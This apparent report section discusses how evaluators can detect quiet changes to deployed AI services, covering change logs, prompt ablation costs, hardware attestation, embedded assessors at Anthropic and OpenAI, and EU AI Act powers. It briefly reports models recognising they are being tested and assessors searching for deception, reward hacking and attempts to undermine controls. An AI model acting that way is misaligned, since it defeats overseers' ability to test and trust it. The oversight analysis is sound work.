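Asking more questions is a poor way to find a fault that affects few requests. Anthropic's routing error at first affected 0.8 percent of requests. If it had cut the success rate on those requests from 70 to 50 percent, about 90 graded answers from each kind of server would have shown the difference. But an outsider who didn't know which server had replied would have had to collect about 11,000 answers to get 90 from the wrong kind. If every reply carried a label for the server and software version that produced it, the evaluator could compare the servers directly.

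**The change log.** Evaluators can use a log of changes to decide when to test. If a provider records 20 changes a year and the evaluator tests after each one at the 5 percent level, the evaluator should expect about one false alarm a year. With 870 questions per test, this costs about $3,500. That is much cheaper than testing every day, but a log contains only the changes engineers know they made. Hourly tracking of log probabilities, where a service provides them, could catch some of the others. If an alarm has no matching entry in the log, the evaluator has something specific to ask about.

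Some entries, such as the exact rules of a new safety classifier, would help attackers. For these, the provider could publish the date and the component immediately and show the details only to auditors. METR keeps a similar record for its own work. When it updated its review of an Anthropic risk report in May 2026, it published both versions with a list of the differences (METR, 2026).

**Ablation of prompts.** Testing each line of a long prompt takes many answers because every extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. If a system prompt has 50 lines, removing each in turn and testing at the 5 percent significance level would flag two or three lines that have no effect. Dividing the significance level by 50 keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5 percent, but each comparison then needs about 1,890 questions to detect a 3-point effect. Running those questions on the full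 prompt and the 50 shortened ones requires about 96,000 answers.

A cheaper design is to keep or drop each line at random for every question, so that each answer provides evidence about all 50 lines. If the model gets about 70 percent of the questions right, around 16,000 answers are enough. The drawback is that half the prompt is missing on average, so the model almost never works with the instructions that customers get. A line that matters only when another line is present will appear to have about half its real effect. Anthropic's engineers used the simpler method on Claude Code in April 2026, after users had complained, and could have done so before release for the same cost.

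Cai and colleagues suggested using hardware certificates to prove which model is running. These certificates rely on a cryptographic fingerprint of the code and parameters. Altering a single parameter changes the fingerprint completely, so even the smallest edit can be detected.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot of this method by Google and AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They planned to run the model on open software that outsiders could inspect, but this took too much engineering. Some of Google's private code remained, so "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". Outsiders also couldn't rebuild Google's operating system to check it, and Google's own services signed and verified the certificates. Such a certificate would be very useful to a customer worried about an accidental mix-up, but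 less useful to one who suspected Google of deception, because that customer would still be relying on Google.

The extra computing was less than 5 percent, a figure the pilot's report took from measurements by the chipmaker Nvidia. Most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review.

**An evaluation needs queries that the model cannot recognise as a test.** Hidden audit sets stop a provider from learning which answers an auditor will check, but a model may still recognise a test by its content. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists models' awareness of being evaluated among the reasons that testing only the finished model is inadequate.

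Real user requests are the hardest to recognise as test questions, but they contain private information and come without correct answers, so someone has to remove the personal details and grade the replies by hand. The evaluator also has to keep replacing the questions, because a provider that has seen them once can recognise them the next time. However, replacing all of them makes scores hard to compare between rounds. Keeping half the questions and replacing the other half each round is a reasonable compromise. If scores rise only on the old half, the provider or the model has probably learned those questions.

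METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post before publication. METR understood informally that the teams would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight".

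Such a right can distort the public record even if a company seldom uses it. Suppose evaluators write 20 reports, five find a serious problem, and companies block four of those five. The public sees 16 reports, one of which describes a serious problem, so the rate of serious problems appears to be about 6 percent instead of 25 percent.

METR also thinks it is reasonable for developers to check reports for secrets, since they would otherwise share less. A workable compromise is to let the developer remove details and give the evaluator the right to disclose the removals and say whether they affect the conclusions. Several of the arrangements that began in 2026 include this right.

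### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices. These embedded assessors have much better access than most earlier auditors had. The table compares their terms with METR's review of an Anthropic risk report and with the European Commission's legal powers.

| Arrangement | Access | Limits on publication | Small changes after release |
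|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, employee-like | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | Not the purpose, though the access might reveal some |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models and records | Redactions; OpenAI's formal confirmation for some information from staff | Not covered |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models and evaluations | Redactions; nothing about models used only inside OpenAI | Not covered |
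| METR's review of Anthropic's risk report | The report and some unpublished evidence | The public version leaves out some examples | Not covered |
| European Commission | Can request a model and its source code | Must protect trade secrets | Only if they raise legal or serious safety concerns |

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced METR's access on October 15. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions. It is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the METR team has company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026)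 reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes.

Even without a veto, a company can keep readers from seeing the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could speed up other AI developers. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kind of material is missing, but they can't use the list to check METR's reasoning.

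Redactions were much less of a problem earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

METR's October 2026 review of another Anthropic document, the section of its risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings, shows why unpublished evidence matters. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples missing from the public version led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review assessed an argument about one kind of risk at one point in time, so it could not show whether a default or a prompt changed the following week.

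### OpenAI's assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. In September, Sam Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce does not have comparable access.

Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores answers). It can ask OpenAI for more access, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment, and the complete report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce's public findings will all concern released models because of the restriction on models used only inside OpenAI.

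Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a search for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces more of the pilot's terms. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

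The critics interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought this was too little. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

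The missing messages matter particularly for small changes, because engineers write formal documents about a new model but may mention a changed flag or a shift in traffic only in a chat with colleagues. An assessor who never sees those chats has to know which change to ask about.

For the period before release, OpenAI's terms meet some of the eight requirements. METR can test checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and these serve as fixed reference versions. Apollo gets records of interventions in training, which resemble a change log, and can also see training data and flagged behaviour. Goodfire will study models' internals, but mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

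A six-week assessment followed by a report would have come too late for users in all seven of the accidental changes described in post-mortems by OpenAI and Anthropic, because the companies began to reverse them within 4 to 34 days. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish. That is sensible for a security hole, but it delays news that customers need in order to recheck recent work.

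These assessors are looking for much greater dangers than a coding assistant with a faulty memory, and having them test chatbots daily would be wasteful. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. Of the three, repeatable tests would help most in revealing small changes. An outside group could run them on the live service while the assessors inside the company checked its change log against the results.

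### The European Commission's powers

Unlike the assessors, the European Commission doesn't need a company's invitation. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Providers have to keep technical documentation up to date and hand it over on request. If the documentation isn't enough to judge whether a provider complies, or if the Commission suspects risks that could affect the whole of society, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it.

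The law lets the Commission request access to a model through an API or other technical means, including the source code, despite Google's earlier argument. The Commission can also restrict the model's sale or order its withdrawal. Fines can reach 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can therefore require companies to provide some of what they now provide voluntarily, particularly access to model internals and up-to-date documentation. It could also use these powers to request an old version of a model and compare it with the current one. But the Act doesn't require providers to publish a log of every prompt edit or certify which model answered each request, and the Commission must protect trade secrets in anything it publishes.

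The Commission's powers continue after a model's release, so they suit later changes better than a single test before release does. A hidden limit like Fable 5's could justify an evaluation if the limit kept the Commission from accurately judging a dangerous ability. The line that shortened Claude Code's replies, which Anthropic removed after four days, almost certainly could not justify one.
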